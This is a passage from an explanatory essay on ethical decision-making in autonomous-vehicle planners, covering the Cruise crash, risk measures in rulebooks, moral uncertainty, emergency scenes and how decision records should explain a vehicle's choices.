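Another version, on humanoid robots, saved time by sampling only some of the possible actions. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), this engine could interrupt the robot's plan and set new goals to reduce harm. If the world changed while the robot pursued these goals, the engine could set newer ones that took priority. This lets the robot react to new information, but it can also lead the robot to start several rescues without finishing any.

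An autonomous vehicle risks the same failure because it plans many times a second. With the first set of weights in the pavement scene, holding speed and stopping score almost the same, so small changes in the forecast could make the planner alternate between them. If a brief touch of the brakes prompts a pedestrian to cross and the vehicle then continues at about 15 m/s, the expected collision score rises as much as twentyfold, from 0.225 to 225 × 0.02 = 4.5, even though either option would have been acceptable if the vehicle had kept to it.

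A simple remedy is to let the planner switch options only when the new one's cost is lower by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the vehicle would keep its current choice in this example, since the costs differ by only 0.048. The margin must be small enough that the vehicle still responds when somebody steps out. It also favors whichever option the planner chose first, so who gets hurt may depend on which danger the sensors detected earlier.

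### How haste affects human judgement

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car and had them choose between two lanes. Each lane usually held an obstacle that the car would hit, but one was sometimes empty. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in some trials and one second in others. The analysis covered 909 trials at each time limit.

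When one lane was empty, participants hit the obstacle in the other lane in 2.8 per cent of the slow trials and 12 per cent of the fast ones. Sütfeld and colleagues treat these as mistakes, since nobody had a reason to hit anything. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted 91.6 per cent of the slow choices and 80.8 per cent of the fast ones. If participants pressed the wrong key as often when neither lane was empty, these mistakes alone would reduce the accuracy to about 83.5 per cent. Most of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from clumsiness rather than a change in moral judgement.

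Suter and Hertwig, whose study Sütfeld and colleagues summarise, gave people either up to eight seconds to answer or three minutes to think before answering. In dilemmas with a strong conflict, such as the footbridge case, people under time pressure chose to save the greater number less often. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* report a similar finding by Trémolière and Bonnefon. Time pressure made people less likely to choose to save the greater number when a killing would save relatively few people, but made no difference when it would save the most.

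Greene explains results like these with two mental processes: a quick emotional reaction against breaking a rule and a slower calculation of the consequences. Fiery Cushman instead distinguishes a process that assigns value to an action based on past experience from one that predicts where the action will lead. According to the lecture notes, the evidence is open to other interpretations.

Driving studies don't always fit the idea that haste favours rules. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) gave 189 people four seconds to choose between hitting one person and hitting two, four or six. In each comparison, at most 12 of them hit the larger group. Four seconds were evidently enough to count the people, but the study did not test a shorter limit, so one second might have produced a different result.

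How researchers present a dilemma may also affect people's choices. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 10 per cent of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge in a written version, but up to 70 per cent pushed him in virtual reality. For traffic dilemmas, *How does the method change what we measure?* found only minor differences between the two formats. It is therefore doubtful that results from written footbridge cases apply to driving.

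The experiments are an even worse guide to software. People calculate consequences slowly because their attention and working memory are limited, while a computer can compare one victim with five almost instantly. The slow step for a computer is forecasting what will happen, which it often has to do to follow rules too. The participants could also see what each choice would hit, whereas a vehicle has to estimate whether it will hit anybody at all.

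Sütfeld and colleagues argue that software should match human decisions made in the same context, and that people's inconsistency under time pressure supports leaving such decisions to algorithms. These two claims are in tension. The one-second trials resemble an emergency more closely, but they are a worse record of what the participants wanted. Designers who want to use human judgements should prefer those made with enough time, and can then build a vehicle that applies them in a fraction of a second.

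### Fast and slow components

Some designs pair a fast component that keeps the vehicle under control with a slower one that reasons about the situation. Winfield's robot is a simple example. Its controller acted ten times a second and used infra-red sensors to avoid obstacles, while its consequence engine ran twice a second. According to Robohub, the engine worked alongside the controller as a "governor" that blocked bad actions but did not choose among the good ones.

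Waymo applies a similar idea on a much larger scale by pairing fast sensor processing with a vision-language model. Its vehicles can also send questions to remote assistants, who are slower still. A vehicle can wait for an assistant in Michigan to answer while it is stopped behind a school bus, but not while it is approaching pedestrians at 15 m/s.

The safety of such a design depends on what happens when the slow component is late. In the robot experiment, only the consequence engine took account of the hole, and Winfield and colleagues had chosen a start and a goal that would otherwise have led A straight into it. If the engine had stopped, the infra-red sensors would not have helped, because the hole was not a physical obstacle. A fast component therefore needs its own protection against the worst dangers, even if crude.

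The slow component also has to start early. Suppose a model takes one second to recognise that a group of pedestrians includes small children and to recommend more caution. If it starts when they are 25 metres away, the vehicle has only 10 metres left when the answer arrives. If a child then steps out, the vehicle hits the child at 8.1 m/s even if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the model starts at 60 metres, the answer arrives at 45 metres, and the vehicle can still slow down gently before it gets close.

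Late answers can also be out of date. For example, the slow component might permit the vehicle to cross the centre line because the opposite lane is clear. If a car then appears and both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 30 metres every second. Such a permission should expire quickly unless the fast component can confirm that the lane is still clear. A prohibition can usually remain in force until the slow component withdraws it, because staying behind a cyclist for another second does little harm. However, the fast component needs authority to override a prohibition that blocks the only escape from a collision.

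### Whether rules suit emergencies

These designs may seem to support using rules in emergencies and weighing consequences when planning ahead. Rules are often quicker to apply, and other people can anticipate them.

Rule-following is not always easier to build than consequentialist reasoning. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield considers consequences the more practical starting point because a robot can estimate them by simulation. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty. Rulebooks weaken that claim, since they give a planner precise requirements to follow. But a planner that follows them may not have an ethics of duty, because its rules may depend on how much harm an action causes, which is a consequence.

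Forecasts can also be more reliable in an emergency than in ordinary planning. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can move only 1.5 metres in the next second, but could be almost anywhere on the street within twenty seconds. Once a pedestrian is in the road, the planner can quickly calculate the impact speed for each of a few trajectories. A planner that followed a fixed rule to brake in its lane would not use that calculation when it is most accurate.

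Conversely, rules often help a vehicle plan ahead. A limit of 30 km/h near schools protects children whom the sensors have not yet detected and whose movements no planner can forecast. Precedents can do the same if a panel has judged how fast a vehicle should approach a busy pavement.

Designers can decide in advance how bad each kind of injury is, which rule has priority and which past verdicts are binding, and they can choose a speed that leaves the vehicle time to respond. Whether it reasons from rules, cases or consequences, the vehicle must still measure positions, speeds and the remaining room at the time. A rule that depends on thousands of simulated futures may be too slow for an emergency, where a simple comparison of impact speeds may be fast enough.

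## Deciding under uncertainty

An autonomous vehicle's planner can work from a false description of the road, which extra computing time does not correct. It can also misjudge how other people will respond to the vehicle, and its designers can be wrong about what the vehicle ought to do. These uncertainties need different remedies. A better camera may reveal that somebody is lying in the road, but it will not show whether a pedestrian on the pavement will take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. Knowing both for certain would still not settle how much risk the vehicle may impose on the pedestrian.

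### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her beneath it. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline.

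| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane when the taxi is 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
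| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds makes the software begin a stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent found that the taxi moved a second time because its software wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the taxi instead of in front of it and classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore selected a stop in the outermost lane rather than an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from recognizing this.

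According to Exponent, better recognition of human beings would not have prevented this, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The software was wrong about where the woman was. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. Koopman points out that such a stop need not be the least risky option. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. Even so, Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

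### The same false picture under each mode

A planner that ranked collision avoidance above every other rule would probably have made the same mistake. The ranking is sound, but if the planner wrongly locates the pedestrian beside the vehicle, it predicts no collision from pulling forward. Staying put does worse on the traffic-flow rule, so the vehicle moves.

A case-based planner would have described the scene with factors such as "side impact" and "blocking a traffic lane", and might well have found a precedent for clearing the road. It could have distinguished that precedent only if its vocabulary included a factor such as "person recently lost from tracking". Because that factor counts against moving, the planner would have been free to stay put if the panel had never weighed it.

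Weighing consequences gives some protection if the planner receives probabilities instead of a single best guess. Suppose designers rate dragging a person as 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for the minute a remote assistant needs to look at the video. The vehicle should then wait whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds one in 10,000. After a vehicle has hit something and lost track of a nearby pedestrian, a lower estimate would be hard to justify. But if the perception software reports "side impact" as a fact, the planner never receives that probability, and its cost function cannot recover it.

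All three modes therefore need a safeguard that does not depend on the main description of the scene. Koopman proposes that a vehicle should not move after a collision until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath. He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance, whereas the Cruise taxi waited about a twentieth of a second. He suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged designs that clear the road quickly. If so, Cruise had a reason for the manoeuvre but gave too little weight to the exceptional case.

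The safeguard that finally stopped the taxi was much cruder. The woman's body resisted the taxi's motion, which made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software responded to the mismatch without identifying its cause. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A rule like this can work from any measurement that doesn't fit normal driving. However, it can cause needless stops on ice, and in this case it acted four seconds too late.

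Cruise updated the software and recalled it in November 2023. A narrow repair, such as correcting the test for side impacts, would not solve the general problem, because the software's next false description of a crash will probably contain a different error.

### A forecast treated as a fact

The events before the impact involved uncertainty about what other people would do. The pedestrian entered the crossing against the signal and took 2.6 seconds to walk through the taxi's lane. During that time, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. She did leave the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

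Koopman notes that the pedestrian might have seen the Nissan and run back across the taxi's path. California's rule would have guarded against this without a forecast, because it requires a driver approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to slow down or take whatever other action is needed to keep the pedestrian safe. A precedent that approved slowing for "a person on the crossing" would have done the same. A consequentialist planner would have slowed only if it gave enough weight to the chance that the forecast was wrong.

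The taxi's forecasts for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. Exponent's report suggests that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, but the report's own figures make that hard to believe. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have stopped within 6.55 metres from 18.4 mph, including the delay in the brakes. At the moment of the first collision, the taxi was moving slightly slower than that and was more than 20 metres away, so it had room to stop. Whether a planner should brake for every collision in the next lane is a separate question.

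### Four ways to measure risk

A planner that considers several possible futures has to compare trajectories across them. In the rulebook Wongpiromsarn published in March 2026, the violation of each rule is a random quantity *f*, whose value depends on what other road users do. A risk measure reduces *f* to one number.

- The average, E[*f*], is calculated in the same way as expected harm.
- The worst case is the largest violation that has any probability of occurring.
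- The value at risk, VaR, at level α is the smallest number that the violation stays at or below with a probability of at least α: VaR_α(*f*) = min{ *d* : Pr(*f* ≤ *d*) ≥ α }.
- The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Its general definition is CVaR_α(*f*) = inf_β { β + E[max(*f* − β, 0)] / (1 − α) }, where inf_β means the lowest value over all choices of β.

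In the pavement scene, the collision rule scores a violation as the square of the impact speed. A vehicle that holds its speed has a 0.001 chance of a violation of 225, so a tenth of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are collisions and the rest are harmless. This gives a CVaR of 22.5 at α = 0.99. If the vehicle slows gently, the chance of a collision is 0.01, so the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are all collisions and the CVaR is 175.

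| Trajectory | Average | Worst case | VaR, α = 0.995 | VaR, α = 0.9995 | CVaR, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in lane | 0.225 | 225 | 0 | 225 | 22.5 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 1.75 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. The worst case ignores probability, so a planner that minimises it may never pass a pedestrian. VaR ignores how bad the rare outcomes are, so at α = 0.995, holding speed scores zero at both 15 m/s and 30 m/s. CVaR rises from 22.5 to 90 when the speed doubles, but someone has to choose α.

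All four measures also depend on which scenarios the planner includes. Even the worst case is only the worst of the scenarios that a person or program supplied. If no scenario had contained a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian, none of the four measures would have counted it.

### The pavement scene with thresholds

Wongpiromsarn's rulebook also gives each rule a threshold γ, the amount of risk that is acceptable under that rule. If ρ is the risk measure, the violation that enters the ranking is

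*r*_risk(*τ*) = max{ ρ(*r*_*τ*) − γ, 0 },

where *τ* is the trajectory and *r*_*τ* is its uncertain violation of rule *r*. Every trajectory at or below the threshold counts as fully compliant, and lower rules decide between them.

The next table keeps the earlier order of priority and leaves the thresholds for traffic flow and comfort at zero.

| Measure and threshold for the collision rule | Lane threshold below 1 m | Lane threshold of 1 m or more |
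|---|---|---|
| VaR with α up to 0.999, threshold 0 | Hold speed | Hold speed or move out |
| VaR with α above 0.999, threshold 0 | Brake hard | Move out |
| Worst case, threshold from 175 up to but not including 225 | Slow gently | Move out |
| Worst case, threshold of 225 or more | Hold speed | Hold speed or move out |

The first row is equivalent to tolerating a collision chance of 0.001. Holding speed just meets that limit and breaks no other rule. If the tolerance is any lower, holding speed and slowing gently both break the top rule. The vehicle then moves out of its lane if going a metre outside it is acceptable, and otherwise brakes.

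The risk under this tolerance adds up over many trips. A vehicle that passes a thousand such groups, with a 0.001 risk of hitting somebody each time, has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The probabilities are illustrative, but they show that a regulator can't judge a threshold for one encounter without knowing how often it occurs.

The third row does justify gentle slowing, though poorly. A threshold of 175 allows an impact at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h. Because the worst case ignores probability, the same threshold would also allow a trajectory that was certain to hit somebody at that speed. Gentle slowing is also ten times as likely as holding speed to end in a collision. Wongpiromsarn adds that CVaR can select gentle slowing when α exceeds about 0.9987. The collision threshold must still be at least 175, because below that, braking and moving out do better on the top rule.

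Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in every case and that the choice depends on the measure and the acceptable risk. This is true within the formalism, but some settings are easier to defend than others, and a designer would find it difficult to explain the third row to the pedestrians.

Wongpiromsarn proves that all trajectories that meet every threshold are equally good. Suppose the vehicle could give the pedestrians another half metre while staying in its lane, with no loss of speed or comfort. Under the first row, that trajectory would rank no higher. Designers can fix this by adding a second collision rule, with a threshold of zero, at the bottom of the rulebook. It would break ties in favour of safety without overturning any preference set by the rules above it.

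### Risk thresholds in control

Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 extension to control applies the same thresholds while the software searches for a trajectory. At each rule, the algorithm minimizes the excess risk, which is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold. The earlier highway merge was a test of this method.

A search that ends early cannot always find the smallest excess, so the algorithm also returns a certified gap for each rule. Suppose the best trajectory found has an excess collision risk of 2, and the algorithm can prove that no other trajectory is below 1.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5. The algorithm then keeps every candidate that might have an excess of up to 2 before applying the next rule. That rule may therefore favour a trajectory with an excess of 2 even if one with 1.5 exists. Because a less important rule can override a more important one within the gap, designers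 should decide in advance how large a gap they will accept for collisions.

The proof assumes that a small change in the trajectory never causes a sudden jump in the risk. VaR can violate this assumption. In the pavement scene, at α = 0.999, VaR jumps from 0 to 225 as soon as the chance of a collision rises above 0.001. CVaR rises smoothly there, so it suits this algorithm better, and Wongpiromsarn used it in the merging test.

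The September version also allows for uncertainty in sensing and in estimates of the present situation, not only in other people's behaviour. A possible person beneath the vehicle could therefore count as a scenario. If that scenario had a probability of 1 per cent, it would make up the entire tail that CVaR measures at α = 0.99, whereas an average would count only a hundredth of its severity. The perception software would still have to supply that probability to the planner.

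### Uncertainty about what is right

Even if the vehicle knows where everyone is and has accurate probabilities for what they will do, its designers may disagree about whether holding speed is permissible, or doubt their own view. Neither a ranking of rules nor a set of weights records that doubt, and precedents record it only when different panels have reached contradictory verdicts.

Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, the same Kim who wrote with Hooker about deriving rules from reasons, address this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017). They recommend that programmers treat moral theories somewhat as they treat uncertain facts. Philosophers usually call the method maximising expected choiceworthiness. Designers assign each theory *k* a credence *C*ₖ, which is their degree of confidence that it is correct, and the theory gives each option *u* a score *W*ₖ(*u*) for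 how choiceworthy it is. They then select the option with the highest value of

*C*₁·*W*₁(*u*) + … + *C*ₙ·*W*ₙ(*u*).

The method is attractive because it accounts for what is at stake if designers are mistaken about which theory is right. If two options are almost equally good under one theory, but one of them is gravely wrong under another, designers who have some confidence in both theories have a reason to avoid that option. Following only the theory they find most probable would ignore those stakes.

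In the pavement scene it is easier to count costs and pick the lowest, which comes to the same thing. Let the designers have a credence of 0.9 in a theory that weighs harms with the first set of weights, under which holding speed costs 0.225 and braking hard costs 0.2725. They have a credence of 0.1 in a theory of duty that forbids exposing people on the pavement to a danger the vehicle could avoid. Holding speed breaches that duty, and braking does not. If a breach has a cost of *K*, the totals are

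hold speed: 0.9 × 0.225 + 0.1 × *K* = 0.2025 + 0.1*K*;

brake hard: 0.9 × 0.2725 = 0.245.

The vehicle brakes if *K* is greater than about 0.43. A needless emergency stop counts as a loss of 0.2725 under the harm-weighing theory, so the result depends on whether a breach of duty is worse than about 1.6 needless stops. Neither theory settles this, because one measures harm and inconvenience, the other classifies acts as permitted or forbidden, and they share no common unit. This problem of comparing theories affects the result as much as the credences do.

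One theory can also dominate all the others. If the duty is absolute, *K* is infinite, and even a one-in-a-billion credence in it makes the vehicle brake for every group of pedestrians. If the designers also give some credence to an absolute ban on endangering the driver behind by braking hard, braking and not braking are both infinitely bad in expectation, and the formula can't rank them.

A common fix is to rescale each theory so that its best available option scores 0 and its worst scores 1. The vehicle then brakes if the credence in the duty exceeds about 3 per cent, and no theory can have infinite weight. But the scale now depends on which options the planner generated, so adding a trajectory that nobody would choose can change how much the duty counts. Suppose the planner adds a trajectory across the pavement that has a harm of 100 under the harm-weighing theory and also breaches the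 duty. Rescaling then shrinks the difference in harm between holding speed and braking to almost nothing, and a credence of 0.05 per cent in the duty is enough to make the vehicle brake.

Designers can make some progress without an exchange rate by discarding every option that is worse than another under one theory and no better under the other theory. Gentle slowing breaches the duty, as holding speed does, and is worse under the harm-weighing theory. Moving out respects the duty, as braking hard does, but is also worse under the harm-weighing theory, so only holding speed and braking hard remain. A rulebook treats two unranked rules in the same way. Keeping both options reflects what the designers know more accurately than a total based on an invented value of *K*.

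Someone must still choose between the remaining two, and a manufacturer's credences probably should not settle the matter. They measure how confident its staff are in a moral theory, which gives the pedestrians no reason to accept the outcome. A legislature could make the choice openly and revise it later, as Reed and colleagues propose for goal functions.

### When the system has no answer

Planning software can detect some cases in which its precedents or rules don't determine a choice. In Horty's model, the planner is free to choose when no precedent binds it. In a rulebook, several trajectories are optimal when unranked rules conflict. Designers could treat either result as a sign that nobody has settled what the vehicle should do.

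A cost function has no comparable signal, because some trajectory always has the lowest total. Designers can add one, for example by flagging cases in which plausible forecast errors would reverse the ranking of trajectories. Systems that retrieve the most similar recorded scene return one even if nothing in memory is close, so the software should also report how far that scene is from the current one and treat a large distance as a warning.

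Some software discards, before the vehicle drives, the information that another trajectory may have been equally defensible. Wongpiromsarn's control algorithm does this because it works from a completed ranking. Keeping the original, incomplete order and checking the final candidates against it would restore that information.

Many gaps are harmless. If two trajectories differ only slightly in comfort and delay, the planner can take either, as long as it then keeps to its choice. Gaps that concern injury need more caution. If there is time, the vehicle can slow early, keep other options open and ask a remote assistant. Otherwise, it needs a default manoeuvre that its designers chose for that kind of gap. In both cases, it can store the scene so that a panel can judge it or a regulator can rank the rules before the next vehicle meets the same problem.

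The more dangerous failure is a confident answer in a situation that the designers never considered. Suppose that under precedent A the vehicle should move out because people are near the kerb and the oncoming lane is empty, but a fire hose now lies across that lane. If the software has no factor for hoses, the case looks identical to A and the planner follows it. A rulebook without a rule about hoses records no violation, and a cost function records no harm. The planner receives a warning only if the perception software can report an object it does not recognise.

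### Police, ambulances and temporary traffic control

The hose example is realistic. San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses in the first part of 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. She described vehicles that drove over hoses, stopped in front of fire stations and stood still at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes.

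Three years later, in a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these scenes are rare "edge cases".

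Koopman uses the same term for the Cruise crash, in which Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Such an insufficiency means everything worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. If emergency scenes are ordinary, the developer should have given the planner a precedent or rule for them and can't defend a bad response by pointing out that it had none.

These scenes also show that stopping and asking for help is not always a safe default. It was the right response for the Cruise taxi after its collision, but a vehicle that does this in front of an ambulance causes the obstruction that NHTSA complains about. Vehicles need at least two defaults. They should stay still after possible contact with a person, and they should clear the way for emergency vehicles. These defaults conflict if an ambulance needs to pass a vehicle that may have somebody underneath. The vehicle should then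 stay still until a person at the scene gives other instructions. In San Francisco, responders used the taxi's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep it where it was.

The three modes apply differently when an officer waves traffic through a red light. A rulebook can resolve the conflict by ranking directions from an authorised person above the signal. Establishing that the person is authorised is harder, because a passer-by in a reflective jacket may wave too. Weighing consequences helps when the vehicle cannot be sure. Creeping forward at walking pace behind other cars risks little even if the person is an impostor, but crossing a busy junction at speed could kill somebody. Judged cases can cover gestures and arrangements of cones that are hard to define in words, although roadworks vary so much that a close match may be rare.

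Remote assistants can interpret what the software cannot, but they also make mistakes, as when one told a Waymo vehicle in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. US Senator Edward Markey (2026) reported in a letter to NHTSA that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for these assistants vary widely. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that regulators should know what an assistant may authorise, how the company logs it and how quickly the authority can be withdrawn. It also argues that manufacturers should have to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops. That is a better test than asking whether the software has a rule for every situation, because a tester can stage a scene that the developers have not seen.

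Regulators have begun to address parts of this problem. Texas will require emergency response plans from operators, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). At the federal level, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces work on performance standards for autonomous vehicles and the first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. If a standard tested only whether a vehicle stops when it is unsure, a vehicle that blocks ambulances could pass. The standard also needs to test where the vehicle stops and how soon a firefighter can get it to move.

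## How a vehicle can state which mode decided

When an autonomous vehicle drives over a fire hose or makes an emergency stop beside a quiet pavement, somebody will want to know why. The manufacturer can usually give a plausible reason, but it is harder to show that this reason influenced the choice.

### Explanation, justification and rationalisation

An explanation of a choice identifies what produced it. A justification gives considerations that make the choice acceptable, whether or not they influenced it. An after-the-fact rationalisation is a justification presented as an explanation. Suppose a planner runs out of time beside the pedestrians and brakes by default. The company then states that the vehicle braked because lane keeping outranks passenger comfort. This statement may describe the rulebook correctly, and it may justify the stop, but it is false as an explanation because the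 planner never compared the rules.

Hooker and Kim distinguish an action's reasons from its physical causes. They claim that their approach also lets a machine explain its actions, because its instructions already have the form "if these reasons apply, do this". That works if the program tests those conditions when it chooses, since the reasons are then also causes. If a neural network chooses without using a stored list of reasons, the list can justify the choice but can't explain what caused it.

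A statement about the mode of deliberation is therefore a claim about causes, and a simple test gives it a definite meaning. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, use the following definition. In a causal model *M* where the agent takes option *w*, the fact *y* is a but-for cause of *φ* if

*M*, *w* ⊨ *y* ∧ *φ* and *M*_¬*y*, *w* ⊨ ¬*φ*.

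The first part means that *y* and *φ* are both true. The second means that forcing *y* to be false, while leaving the rest of the model alone, makes *φ* false. Under the ranked rules for the pavement scene, "the lane rule made the vehicle brake" passes this test. Without that rule, the vehicle moves out of the lane, because doing so is better for traffic flow and comfort than braking is, and no worse on collisions.

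The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Lindner and Bentzen mention somebody who shoots a man already dying of poison, where neither the shot nor the poison is a but-for cause of death. A vehicle that runs a rulebook and a cost function side by side has the same problem whenever both select braking, because it would still brake if either one were disabled. Its behaviour can't show which one determined the action, so the software has to record which output it sent to the steering and brakes.

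### What a decision record must hold

A decision record stores the inputs, alternatives and grounds for one choice. For every mode, it includes the time, the software and map versions, the scene as the planner received it, the trajectories the planner generated and the one it selected, but the grounds differ from mode to mode.

| Mode | Grounds of the choice | For each rejected trajectory | Settings needed to interpret them |
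|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules | The deciding rule and its rank | Its violation of each rule the planner checked, and the rule that eliminated it | Order of priority, risk measures, thresholds |
| Weighing consequences | Forecast probabilities, estimated harms and the total cost | Every term of its cost | Weights, version of the harm model |
| Following precedents | The precedent, its stated reason and the matched factors | The precedent that excluded it, if any | Definitions of the factors, the precedents in force that day |

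The record also needs to state what selected the mode, such as a fixed setting, a harm threshold, a missed deadline or an instruction from a remote assistant. In the example of the planner that ran out of time, "deadline missed, default applied" is the whole explanation, and adding a table of rule violations would mislead readers.

The record should list an alternative as rejected only if the planner generated it. If the planner generated no trajectory that left the lane, that is why the vehicle stayed in it. An engineer can add such a trajectory afterwards and rerun the planner on the stored inputs to see how it would have been ranked, but this does not explain the original choice. If a planner discards a group of trajectories because of a risk estimate, before scoring them for comfort, the record should leave their comfort scores blank instead of filling them in later.

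A planner may work from a ranking of priorities that software has completed. For example, the legislature may have put avoiding collisions first and the manufacturer may have put lane keeping second, while software placed traffic flow above comfort only to complete the list. If the ranking of flow above comfort decides a case, the record should also label that ranking as arbitrary, so that readers don't mistake it for a policy.

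The evidence the software ignored can matter as much as the options it rejected. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of how robots use causal knowledge to explain themselves, lists ignored perceptions as a possible cause of an unexpected result. In the Cruise crash, a record of only the planner's final description would have shown a side impact and a sensible decision to clear the road, but not the woman's feet in the side camera's view.

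Storage is manageable. If a planner runs ten cycles a second and gives each of 100 trajectories four rule scores of four bytes each, the scores take up about 58 megabytes an hour. Storing the trajectories too, with 50 points each and four numbers per point, adds roughly 2.9 gigabytes an hour. A vehicle could overwrite the trajectories every few minutes, except those around hard braking, swerves, collisions and complaints. Vehicles that keep some raw camera data for engineering, which needs far more space, can keep the planner's scores too.

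An end-to-end network has no deciding rule or matched precedent to store. Its developers can keep the inputs and the exact version of the network so that others can replay the choice. They can also have a language model write a reason for the choice, but that reason is another generated output, so they need separate evidence that it is accurate.

### Three explanations of the pavement scene

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "Why this rather than that?", and the alternative determines which facts belong in the answer. For example, suppose the pavement scene has a solid centre line, an empty oncoming lane and brakes that act at once. The planner rejects any option with a collision risk of 0.001 or more, so the ranked rules allow only braking hard or moving out.

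A planner that follows these rules and tolerates no departure from the lane could give this explanation:

> The vehicle braked rather than moving out because moving out would have broken the lane-keeping rule by 1 metre. Both options avoided a collision, and the lane-keeping rule ranks above traffic flow and comfort, the only rules on which moving out did better.

Wongpiromsarn proves that an explanation of this form exists for every optimal trajectory. Let *τ*\* be the optimal trajectory, *τ′* a rejected one and *r*_risk the violation of a rule after applying its risk measure and threshold. If *r′*_risk(*τ′*) < *r′*_risk(*τ*\*) for some rule *r′*, then there is a rule *r*\* of no lower priority than *r′* with

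*r*\*_risk(*τ*\*) < *r*\*_risk(*τ′*).

If the rejected trajectory did better on *r′* and worse only on rules below *r′*, it would be strictly better overall, and *τ*\* would not be optimal. In this example, moving out does better on flow, scoring 0 against 15 for braking, and on comfort, scoring 0 against 12.25. Braking's better score on lane keeping, 0 against 1, offsets both advantages. Wongpiromsarn also shows that the chosen trajectory's advantage must occur in scenarios with a positive probability. Braking has this advantage in all four scenarios, because moving out takes the vehicle out of its lane whatever the pedestrians do.

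If the lane threshold is 1 metre or more, the vehicle moves out. Both trajectories then comply with the lane rule, and braking does no better on any other rule, so moving out involves no trade-off. An accurate explanation includes the threshold: "Moving out stayed within the permitted metre and avoided the delay and discomfort of an emergency stop." Without it, a reader might conclude that this manufacturer ranks comfort above lane keeping.

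In the theorem, "no lower priority" includes rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose comfort and flow are unranked, and a vehicle can either ease down to 12 m/s or brake more sharply and dip briefly to 13 m/s. The first option is better for comfort and the second is better for flow, so either choice has an equally good explanation of this kind. Because that explanation does not show why the planner chose one over the other, the record must also include what broke the tie. The theorem guarantees such an explanation only for optimal trajectories. If a deadline stopped the search early, the selected trajectory may have a disadvantage that nothing offsets.

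A planner with weights of 10 for collisions, 1 for lane keeping and 0.01 for flow and comfort would give a different explanation for the same stop:

> The vehicle braked rather than moving out because braking had the lower expected cost, 0.2725 compared with 1. Neither option led to a collision in the forecast. The expected cost of braking was 0.15 for delay plus 0.1225 for discomfort, while that of moving out was 1 for leaving the lane.

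The weight on collisions does not affect this contrast, although a worried passenger would probably ask about it first. It does matter in explaining why the vehicle braked rather than holding its speed, because holding speed has an expected collision cost of 2.25. The weighted explanation also shows that a lane weight below 0.2725 would have changed the choice.

Under the invented precedent A, in which a panel approved moving out for people near the kerb, the vehicle leaves its lane:

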